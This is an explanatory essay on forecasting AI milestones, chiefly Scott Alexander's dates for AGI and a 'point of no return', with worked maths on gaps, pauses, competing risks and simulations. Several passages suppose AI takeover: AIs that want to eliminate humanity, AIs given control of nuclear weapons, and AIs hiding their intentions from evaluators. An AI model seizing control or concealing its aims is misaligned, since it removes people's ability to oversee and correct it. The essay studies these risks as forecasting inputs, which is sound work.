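Alexander's list gives only three points on each distribution, so a forecaster has to fill in the rest. The simplest way is to spread each quarter of the probability evenly between the points. For AGI, the first quarter runs from June 2026 to the end of 2027. He leaves the last quarter open, but it can run from 2045 to 2100. The last quarter of the gap's distribution lies beyond fifty years, so it can't affect a forecast for 2050.

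If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2034, for example, an average of 19.5 years remain before 2050. Half of all gaps are under ten years and another quarter lie between ten and fifty, so the chance that the gap fits is

$$50\% + 25\% \times \frac{19.5 - 10}{40} \approx 56\%$$

This assumes that the gap is independent of the AGI date. The last column of the table shows the results if the earliest AGI date always goes with the shortest gap, the next earliest with the next shortest, and so on.

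| AGI arrives | Chance | Years left before 2050 | Point of no return by 2050, independent gap | Point of no return by 2050, matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 23 or more | 59% | 100% |
| 2027–2034 | 25% | 16–23 | 56% | 100% |
| 2034–2045 | 25% | 5–16 | 47% | 12% |
| After 2045 | 25% | Under 5 | 2% | 0% |
| All dates | 100% | | 41% | 53% |

Both columns use the same AGI dates and the same gaps, but pair them differently. A quarter of the gaps are longer than fifty years. A gap that long delays displacement past 2050 if AGI arrives in 2027, but doesn't affect a forecast for 2050 if AGI arrives in 2060. Matching assigns all the very long gaps to scenarios where AGI already arrives too late for displacement by 2050. Independence assigns some of them to scenarios where AGI arrives early, and moves short gaps from those scenarios to ones where AGI arrives late, where most of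 them don't lead to displacement by 2050.

The difference is largest for early dates.

| Point of no return by | Independent gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2040 | 28% | 43% |
| 2050 | 41% | 53% |
| 2070 | 56% | 63% |
| Median | 2062 | 2044 |

So adding 10 to 2034 was right only if early AGI is always followed by a short gap. If the gap's length is independent of when AGI arrives, the median is 18 years later.

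Filling in the distributions differently matters less. Putting more probability near the short end of each range of gaps raises the chances for 2050 to about 44% and 55%, and moves the independent median earlier, to the late 2050s. If AGI never arrives in the last quarter of cases, the independent median moves later, to about 2069.

### Whether early AGI means a short gap

Alexander's own reasons suggest that the lengths of the gaps are linked. He gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, as the reason AGI might come early and superhuman AI and superintelligence might follow quickly. Shortages of computing power could delay all three. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also says that if AI research isn't fully automated until 2045, progress afterwards will probably be slower than if this happens in 2027.

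But the diffusion gap should be shorter if AGI arrives late. As Forethought also notes, AI would probably have been deeply integrated into the economy for some time by then, so companies would already have the data centres and the habits. And regulation, the main reason for a long diffusion gap, could be slow whenever AGI comes. If these effects were so strong that early AGI always went with a long gap, the chance of reaching the point of no return by 2050 would be only about 31%.

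That seems unlikely, but so does a perfect match in the other direction. Giving equal weight to independence and perfect matching produces a probability of about 47% by 2050 and a median of about 2055, which is a fairer reading of Alexander's numbers than 2044 or 2062. Forecasts that use this method should state the assumed link between the gaps as well as the gaps themselves, since here the link changes the date by more than a decade.

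### The story and the numbers

Alexander also describes what he calls his modal scenario, for readers who find the approach above too probabilistic. In it, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Superintelligence appears in laboratories at around the same time and spreads very quickly. Economic growth becomes explosive between the late 2030s and the early 2040s, and humanity passes the point of no return around then too.

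His estimates imply a 28% chance of passing the point of no return by 2040 if the gap is independent and 43% if it is matched, so the story reaches that point before his median date even on the faster assumption. That is fine, since a story has to use a single gap, and this one uses about nine years, close to his median gap. A story that ends in the 2040s can't include the quarter of cases where the gap exceeds fifty years.

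The 2031 date is stranger, because Alexander puts 25% of his probability for AGI in the eighteen months to the end of 2027 and spreads the next 25% over seven years. For 2031 to be the most likely year, it would have to hold more than half of that second 25%. He presumably means 2031 as part of a typical course of events, not as the most likely year. A reader who took the story as a forecast would expect dates that are too early and, worse, would not learn that the wait after AGI is the most uncertain part.

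### What has changed since June

Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. He doesn't fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow the discovery of better algorithms, and he admits to some "cowardly" deference to people who expect AGI much later. Lifland and colleagues have since moved their dates earlier in response to METR's November report on Anthropic.

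Earlier AGI dates would have little effect on the sum. Moving the median from 2034 to 2030 and the 75% date from 2045 to 2040 raises the independent chance for 2050 from 41% to about 43%. Keeping the original AGI dates but halving every gap raises it to 50%. Most of the uncertainty is in the gap, so the November evidence matters mainly if it shows that things will also move quickly after AGI.

Some people expect a much shorter gap than Alexander's ten-year median. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who argued with Sanders about the ten steps, now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return during 2027. People with views like these would put the median gap closer to one year, and no choice of AGI date would then support Alexander's answer. Still, faster AI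 research is much better evidence about the gap to superhuman AI than about regulation or factory construction, so a forecaster who shortens the first gap a lot needn't shorten the others as much.

### Adding the pause

All of these dates are conditional on there being no nuclear war and no international pause. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the US decided today that it wanted one and approached China. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to one before the point of no return. The second figure is higher because it allows time for a change of government in Washington or for a disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the 9/11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. He thinks there is an even chance of such a disaster before then.

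Several months later he still seemed to think a global pause probably wouldn't happen, even though he considered it the best plan, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of his position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. A forecaster might hastily conclude that a pause rules out the point of no return before 2050 and multiply each probability by the 60% chance of no pause, which would lower 41% to 24% and 53% to 32%.

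This is too crude, mainly because the 40% is an average over fast and slow worlds. Suppose that governments have a 5% chance of agreeing on a pause in each year before the point of no return. If that point is four years away, the chance that they agree in time is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

If the point of no return is eighteen years away, the chance of a pause before then is 60%. Faster progress may also alarm governments more, but the chance of a pause per year would have to be about four times as high to offset the shorter time. The worlds that reach the point of no return by 2050 are the fast ones, so they probably have less than a 40% chance of a pause. In the slow worlds, some pauses would begin only after 2050, too late to affect the forecast.

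Oscar makes a similar simplification in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* when adding a forecast of slowdowns to the AI Futures Project's dates. Oscar explicitly assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI comes early or late, and calculates that the median date for TED-AI moves seven to nine months later.

A pause may also end in time. Alexander says that nobody would have to use all of the 20 to 50 years, and he discusses pauses as short as five. An invented example with the matched gaps shows how much this matters. Say that 30% of the worlds that would have crossed by 2050 pause first, that half of those pauses last five years, and that the rest last past 2050. About 95% of the worlds with a five-year pause still cross by 2050, because few of them were due to cross in the last five years. Then

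$$53\% \times 70\% + 53\% \times 30\% \times 50\% \times 95\% \approx 45\%$$

which is much closer to the original 53% than to 32%. (To keep the overall chance of a pause at 40%, the slower worlds would need a 51% chance.)

Alexander's later writing gives more reason to expect a pause to end. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents an AI Futures Project scenario, which he helped write, in which the US and China jointly control nearly all AI chips. He calls it a wish list, not a prediction. In it, the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Treaties also break down. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a university's computers could train a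 dangerous AI and inspectors could not find every such computer. He therefore wants the two countries to finish what they need the pause for within a decade or two.

The scenario reaches something like the point of no return around 2040. By then everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, and governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons so that no human can start a war. If those AIs wanted to eliminate humanity, people would presumably have no plausible way to stop them, which is how Alexander defines the point of no return. So the best pause that its supporters can imagine reaches that point at about the same time as his story without a pause, though the pause changes how likely the AIs are to be safe by then.

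There are also reasons to go lower than 45%. The 40% covers only well-designed pauses, and Alexander thinks an agreement with "Pause AI" in its title would probably be a mediocre compromise, which might still delay AI for years. But someone who starts from his numbers should end up well above the 24% to 32% that multiplication gives.

### Why the risk stays at 20%

Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity once it has passed the point of no return. He held that figure before he considered a pause realistic. He admits that a 40% chance of a pause seems to call for lowering it, perhaps to 12% (20% times 0.6), but he keeps it at 20%.

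His first reason is that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, because slow progress and frequent warnings make it easier both to agree on a pause and to solve alignment. Pauses therefore tend to happen where there is less danger to remove. His second reason is that a pause mostly postpones the danger, and his 20% is the chance of catastrophe *ever*, so a delayed catastrophe still counts. He suspects his true figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it when he allows for one, and he rounds both to 20%. He also concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

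This is a reasonable way to treat an eventual risk, but it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast of the risk by 2050. Delaying a catastrophe from 2045 to 2075 doesn't change the eventual risk, but it removes that catastrophe entirely from the 2050 forecast.

Waiting has its own dangers. Alexander offers what he calls fake numbers for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through some kind of social decline. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

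$$0.95^3 \approx 86\%$$

Without a pause, the chance of surviving AI is 80%. During a 30-year pause, the chance of surviving the other dangers is 86%. If early AI would have removed those dangers, the pause improves humanity's odds only if it cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below about 7%, because 86% × 93% is about 80%.

That is a lot to expect if, as Alexander says here, a pause would help alignment only a little. But elsewhere in the same list, he estimates that the risk would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team in a rush. A pause that achieved two-thirds of that reduction would remove as much risk as it added. He thinks even the long pause is probably worth it, partly because it might make dictatorship and lesser disasters less likely, and he calls pauses of around five years "no-brainers".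 His numbers support the short pauses. At the same yearly rates, waiting five years carries a risk of about 2.5%, so the pause lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below 18%.

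## Whether a setback cancels the event or postpones it

Alexander treats a pause as a delay that eventually ends. In the ten-step calculation, a war that delays AGI from 2042 to 2044 counts the same as one that ends AI research for good, because AGI misses the deadline either way. The AI Futures Project leaves out deliberate slowdowns, and the expert panel's medians don't show what the panelists assumed about such slowdowns.

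A permanent ban, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, removes probability from every later date. A temporary pause or war moves probability to later dates, some of them beyond 2050, without reducing the total. An interruption that begins after the event does not change its date. Whether an interruption comes too late depends on which event the forecaster is dating. A pause agreed in 2035 is too late to delay an AGI that arrived in 2031, but it may still delay the point of no return.

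So a forecaster needs to know when a setback might come as well as how likely it is.

### Hazard rates and competing risks

A hazard rate is the chance per year (or per month) that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the idea to losing control of AI. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is only 11%, because each month's 1% applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. With a constant rate *a*, the probability after *t* years is

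$$1 - e^{-at}$$

This formula assumes that nothing else can end the wait. Medical statisticians call an event that would prevent the one they are studying a competing risk. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, by Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, shows how much competing risks can matter with data on 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein. The paper estimates their ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. Nearly half the patients died of something else during the study. A standard method that treats those patients as if they had merely dropped out gives a risk of 30.7%, while counting their deaths as competing events gives 23.5%.

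If *a* is the rate of the event and *b* is the rate of everything that would prevent it, and both are constant, the cumulative incidence by time *t* is

$$\frac{a}{a+b} \times \left(1 - e^{-(a+b)t}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the wait has ended by then, with either outcome. The fraction is the share of endings in which the event came first. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* (Martinuka, von Cube and colleagues, 2023) used this formula for Covid patients, who could either die in hospital or go home.

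Suppose that AI displaces humans at a rate of 4% a year and that something permanently prevents it at a rate of 1.5% a year. Both numbers are invented. Over the 24 years to 2050, a forecaster who ignores prevention gets

$$1 - e^{-0.04 \times 24} \approx 62\%$$

The correct figure is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.055} \times \left(1 - e^{-0.055 \times 24}\right) \approx 53\%$$

There is also a 20% chance that prevention comes first and a 27% chance that neither has happened by 2050.

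A ban or collapse can prevent displacement only if it comes first. Multiplying the 62% by the 70% chance that nothing prevents displacement in the whole 24 years gives 43%, which is ten points too low because it leaves out worlds where AI displaces humans in, say, 2035 and the ban or collapse that would have prevented it comes in 2045.

The error grows with the length of the forecast.

| Years from now | Ignoring prevention | Correct | Multiplying by the chance of no prevention |
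|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| 24 (to 2050) | 62% | 53% | 43% |
| 50 | 86% | 68% | 41% |
| 100 | 98% | 72% | 22% |

The last column peaks after about 32 years and then falls, which a cumulative probability can't do.

Ignoring prevention still gives a valid conditional forecast. Its median here is about 17 years away, against about 21 for the unconditional one.

Assuming constant rates simplifies the arithmetic, but the result also depends on when the risk falls. If all the risk of displacement fell in the first ten years, at a rate that still gave 62% without prevention, the correct figure would be 58%. If it all fell in the last fourteen years, the figure would be 49%, because prevention would have more time to happen first. The shortcut's error is smallest when the event can happen only near the deadline, which is roughly what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected of AGI.

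### Bans that end and pauses that don't

Forecasters will find it hard to tell in advance which interruptions are permanent. Most proposed bans limit the computing power used to train AI, but better methods steadily reduce how much a given capability needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Suppose a dangerous AI system currently needs ten thousand times as much computing power as a treaty allows. It would fit under the limit in about eight years at the slowest rate and in a little over two at the fastest. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but only until dangerous AI needs only computers too common to inspect, as Alexander also warns.

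*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades, but it treats the falling amount of computing power AI needs as a threat to that plan. A steady threefold fall each year would at least give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. A sudden jump in efficiency, or a new kind of AI that needed far fewer chips, might not give that much warning. Treaties can also collapse for political reasons, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that the race might then resume in worse geopolitical conditions.

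A pause can also last longer than intended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

A forecaster can give each interruption a yearly chance of ending instead of labelling it permanent or temporary. Statisticians use similar models for patients. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes one in which patients can leave the illness state but not the death state. In the example above, suppose interruptions still start at 1.5% a year but end at random, after which displacement resumes at its old rate of 4%.

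| Interruptions last | Displacement by 2050 | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 62% | 86% | 100% |
| 5 years on average | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| 20 years on average | 56% | 79% | 100% |
| Forever | 53% | 68% | 73% |

Whether a ban is permanent or lasts 20 years makes fairly little difference to a forecast for 2050, because most 20-year bans would still be in force then or would have ended only shortly before. It makes much more difference to a forecast of whether AI will *ever* displace humans. Two people can therefore disagree completely about whether a ban could last a century and still give similar odds for 2050.

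### Progress during a pause

The table is based on the assumption that AI makes no progress during an interruption. But chip factories may keep running and researchers may keep finding better methods, so a ten-year pause may delay AI by less than ten years.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Progress may resume at its old rate, so that a pause of *D* years delays everything by *D* years. Or developers may quickly catch up with where they would have been. If a pause starts at time *s* and AI was due at a later time *T*, the new date is

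$$T + D \quad \text{(no catching up)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max(T,\ s + D) \quad \text{(full catching up)}$$

The truth is probably somewhere between them, though AI Impacts doesn't know where.

Suppose a pause lasts from 2030 to 2040. AI that was due in 2045 would arrive in 2055 if development never catches up, and in 2045 if it catches up fully. AI that was due in 2032 would arrive in 2042 without catching up. Even with catching up, it would be eight years late, because it can't arrive before the pause ends in 2040. A pause that begins shortly before AI is due therefore delays it by nearly the pause's full length, while one that begins decades earlier may delay it very little.

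Gan has an exact formula for a case between the two. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, but nobody uses them to improve AI. Research capacity doubles every year, and times are in years from the start of the forecast. The new date *T*′ then satisfies

$$2^{T'} = 2^{T} + 2^{s}\left(2^{D} - 1\right)$$

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to beating top experts at everything. A one-year pause at the start of that period delays its end by only about five months.

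The following examples apply the formula to longer periods than Gan studied. Suppose capacity doubles every year and a ten-year pause starts now. AI that was due in 18 months would arrive 8.5 years late, but AI that was due in ten years would arrive only one year late, because the first year after the pause would provide as much research as the ten lost years would have. If capacity doubled every four years instead, the AI due in ten years would arrive about three and a half years late.

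One year is almost certainly too low an estimate of the delay, because the number of chips probably wouldn't keep multiplying during a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that a pause would reduce investment in hardware, although a commenter replies that AI chips have other uses. Companies would also lose the experience, revenue and talent that come from releasing each new model. AI Impacts adds that a huge training run would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also by AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after being held back and found none.

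Researchers disagree about how far methods would improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many past innovations would have been possible under various limits on computing, and concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow such innovation dramatically. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both helped more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

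These findings are compatible, because researchers may be able to *discover* a method on a small computer even if it makes a big difference only on a large one. In that case, better methods would help a company with a full data centre catch up after a pause more than they would help a small secret project break a ban.

Slower chip growth delays later milestones more than earlier ones, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if computing power for research grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that completes them 80% of the time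 arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. By contrast, if training pauses but the supply of chips keeps growing, later milestones are delayed less than earlier ones. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether an agreement would stop chip production or only training.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, rather than labour, limits research. Under that assumption, AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone. The assumption looks weaker now that METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research.

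Growing computing power may also shorten the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both stop. As chips accumulate, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond and needs more expensive monitoring. In the main example, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years. The agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. Both durations come from an illustrative scenario, but they are far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan. A simulation shouldn't assume that every pause lasts its full agreed term.

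The total delay can also be longer than the formal pause. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal and arrives in 2040 with one. The pause lasts only from 2035 to 2040, so half of the ten-year delay comes from the years before it.

### Running a simulation

Formulas become awkward once there are several kinds of interruption. A simulation handles them by inventing thousands of possible histories and counting what happens.

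1. Draw the date on which the event would happen if nothing interrupted AI. To do this, pick a random number between 0 and 1 and find the year when the conditional forecast reaches that probability.
2. Draw a starting date for each kind of interruption, and either a length or a result of "permanent".
3. Go through the interruptions in order of date. Ignore any that starts after the event. If one is permanent, the event never happens. If it is temporary, add the delay, minus whatever progress continues meanwhile, and compare the *new* date with the next interruption.
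4. If the event happens, draw its outcome, such as whether AI control follows. The chance can depend on how that history has gone.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of histories in which the event has happened by 2050 is the forecast for 2050.

Five invented histories show how the steps work.

| Date if uninterrupted | Interruptions | Actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | Pause starting in 2038 | 2034 | People stay in charge |
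| 2036 | Five-year pause from 2031, costing three years of progress | 2039 | AI control |
| 2041 | War from 2035, costing six years, then a permanent ban in 2045 | Never | None |
| 2045 | Ten-year pause from 2040, costing eight years | 2053 | People stay in charge |
| 2060 | None | 2060 | AI control |

The event would happen by 2050 in four of the five histories without interruptions, but interruptions reduce that to two, and AI control follows by 2050 in one of those two. The order of the interruptions matters. In the third history, the ban on its own would have come too late to stop AI in 2041, but the war delayed AI until the ban was in place.

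A spreadsheet can simulate the example with permanent prevention. Cell A1 draws the years until displacement with `=-LN(RAND())/0.04`, and B1 draws the years until prevention with `=-LN(RAND())/0.015`. C1 uses `=IF(AND(A1<B1,A1<=24),1,0)` to record whether displacement happens within 24 years and before prevention. If the row is copied 10,000 times, column C should average about 0.53, give or take one percentage point. A reader who gets 0.43 has probably counted preventions that came after displacement.

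The rates are also uncertain, and a simulation can sample them too. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does something similar with an interactive model of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The reviewers' estimates imply a median of about 9%. Because they disagree so much, the model also shows the spread of their opinions, with about a tenth of experts above 17%. Readers can replace any input with their own and see how the result changes.

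### Common causes

Drawing each event's date separately assumes that the events are independent, which they often aren't. An arms race, for example, may both speed up AI and make war more likely. Bostrom suggests that near-AGI could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. He also suggests that campaigning for a pause could intensify rivalry by drawing attention to how important AI is, and that a pause could cause a recession.

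The remedy is to sample the common cause first and make the rates depend on it. Suppose half of all worlds are in a race, with displacement at 6% a year and permanent prevention at 2.5%. In the other half, the rates are 2% and 0.5%. The chance of displacement by 2050 is then 61% in a race and 36% otherwise, or 49% overall, compared with 53% if both rates are fixed at their averages of 4% and 1.5%. If the two rates varied by the same amounts but independently, the total would be 50%. In this example, the link between the rates lowers the total by only about one percentage point, and most of the drop from 53% comes from uncertainty about how fast AI will progress.

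Links among the setbacks can change the forecast substantially. If war, depression and pandemic each have a 20% chance of interrupting AI development before AI displaces humans, and are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 51%. If they always occur together because the war causes the other two, the chance is 80%. A forecaster who treats one chain of disasters as three separate risks will greatly overestimate the chance of an interruption.

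An AI accident should be modeled differently because it is more likely when AI is close to being very capable. With a constant yearly accident rate, a pause would be less likely the sooner AI arrives. Suppose instead that AI has a 50% chance of causing a frightening accident shortly before it can displace humans, and that such an accident has a 40% chance of producing a pause in time. The chance of a pause is then 20% however fast AI progresses. The simulation should draw the accident's date by counting back from the arrival date, then draw whether governments respond.

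These links are mostly guesses. Even in medicine, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains, nobody can test whether two competing events are independent, because once a patient dies of one cause, doctors can't observe when the other would have occurred. AI forecasters have only one history to observe, so they should run the simulation with several plausible links and report the range of results.

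## How likely slowdown, effective regulation and catastrophe are

To run that simulation, a forecaster needs to know how likely each interruption is, when it would start and how long it would delay AI. Published estimates usually give only the probability. Some of the most striking estimates are for pauses that would delay AI by only a few days.

The longest delays would come from deliberate restrictions. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. The AI Futures Project puts a 5–20% chance on the deal between the US and China in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, or something like it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Prediction markets cover shorter pauses. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported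 that Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training that month, and Solflare gives a price for *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports US officials' view of one possible setback. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), and about catastrophes in general in its 2022 tournament. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, published odds of another pandemic like Covid in *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (2021). For a crash in AI investment, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports traders' bets in *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*.

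| Interruption | Chance | Source and date | Period | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal restriction with no fixed end | 10–50% | Barnett, 2023 | No deadline | Over 10 years |
| Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | Plan A's authors in Rodriguez and Cox, July 2026 | No deadline | 10 years for superintelligence |
| Anthropic pauses training | 40% | Polymarket, 10 October 2026 | By the end of October 2026 | Days to weeks |
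| xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses for safety | 13% | Solflare, undated | Before 2027 | Days to weeks |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | "Unlikely" | US officials, October 2026 | Before 2028 | 2–5 years |
| Nuclear war that kills over 10 million people | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | By 2045 | From little to decades |
| Any catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 20% (experts), 9% (superforecasters) | 2022 tournament | By 2100 | Decades |
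| Pandemic as deadly as Covid | 47–57% | Center for Global Development, 2021 | Within 25 years | Months |
| AI bubble bursts | 6% | Polymarket, 10 October 2026 | By the end of 2026 | 1–2 years |

The delays for company pauses, war, pandemics and a crash are rough judgements.

### Restrictions that last for years

Barnett defined the restriction by how much it delays AI, so a twenty-year ban that delayed AI by only five years wouldn't count. This definition makes the estimate unusually easy to use in a forecast, even though the range is very wide.

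Barnett takes a long restriction seriously mainly because temporary bans often become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, then phased it out completely. The US never banned new nuclear plants, but regulators kept adding requirements, and capacity has hardly grown since 1990. An AI pause might also become permanent because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. If governments demanded such proof before lifting the pause, Barnett thinks companies probably couldn't provide it for decades.

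However, Barnett also argues that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and breaking it would keep getting cheaper. Suppose a ban on making computer hardware raised its price elevenfold. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so hardware progress could undo the increase in about a decade. Barnett also cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued, the increase would disappear in about

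$$\frac{\log_2 11}{1/2.5 + 1/0.75} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

A ban would slow both trends, so it would delay AI by more than two years. But to delay it by more than a decade, governments would have to suppress research as well as make chips expensive.

The lower end of Barnett's range looks more plausible than the upper end. Plan A argues for a long slowdown more strongly than almost anyone, but gives the one it proposes at most a 20% chance. The expert forecasters whose estimate Oscar added to the AI Futures Project's dates gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI, and a delay of more than ten years must be less likely than that. Alexander's 40% chance of a US–China pause is higher, but it includes pauses of only a few years. Barnett's category is broader than Plan A because it includes heavy regulation that nobody planned as a pause. A 10–15% chance of a delay of more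 than ten years seems reasonable.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, would delay some changes by less than ten years. The deal lets AI reach the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, then pauses progress at that level. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. A forecaster should therefore treat Plan A as a long delay for AI control but a short one for economic displacement.

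Plan A also addresses the risk that AI would quickly catch up if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that by then the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so under the plan the two countries would destroy the data centres built since the deal. If they did, most of the delay would remain. But it is hard to be confident that two governments would destroy their most valuable computers just after their agreement had failed.

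### Pauses by a single company

In March 2024 Metaculus forecasters began estimating the chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The community forecast in Metaculus' *labs pausing large training runs* (2024) is 2.5%. By October 2026 traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic alone would pause training within three weeks. The questions are worded differently, but a voluntary pause clearly seemed more plausible by then.

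A long delay had not necessarily become much more likely. In late November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the delay.

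The market on Solflare has even looser terms. It pays out if any of the four companies pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons", which could mean a single experiment. Neither price belongs in a forecast as the chance of a slowdown, because a forecaster would still have to multiply it by the chance that the pause spreads to competitors and lasts, which is most of what the forecaster wanted to know.

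### Rules that exist and rules that change the date

Few existing government rules and agreements on AI limit how fast it improves. California requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, and the US and China established a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for dangerous capabilities. Even mandatory testing delays AI only if the tests take a long time or lead someone to block a model.

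*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November by proposing legislation, though it still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The most important part of the proposal for a forecast is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days voluntarily.

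| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Plan A | 10 years to superintelligence |

Lifland's figures for the waits are medians from wide distributions. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

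The total exceeds 60 days because companies have to wait after every new model. But each wait delays a company by less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation for the 14-day version. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from a takeover, and all progress stops during the waits, the delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, but Häggström still considered it hopelessly inadequate.

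Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, gaining one year would require waiting at least six months after each model. Because the proposal would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, the proposal could eventually turn into the kind of regulation that stalled American nuclear power. The delay would then depend much more on the agency's later decisions than on the waiting period written into the law.

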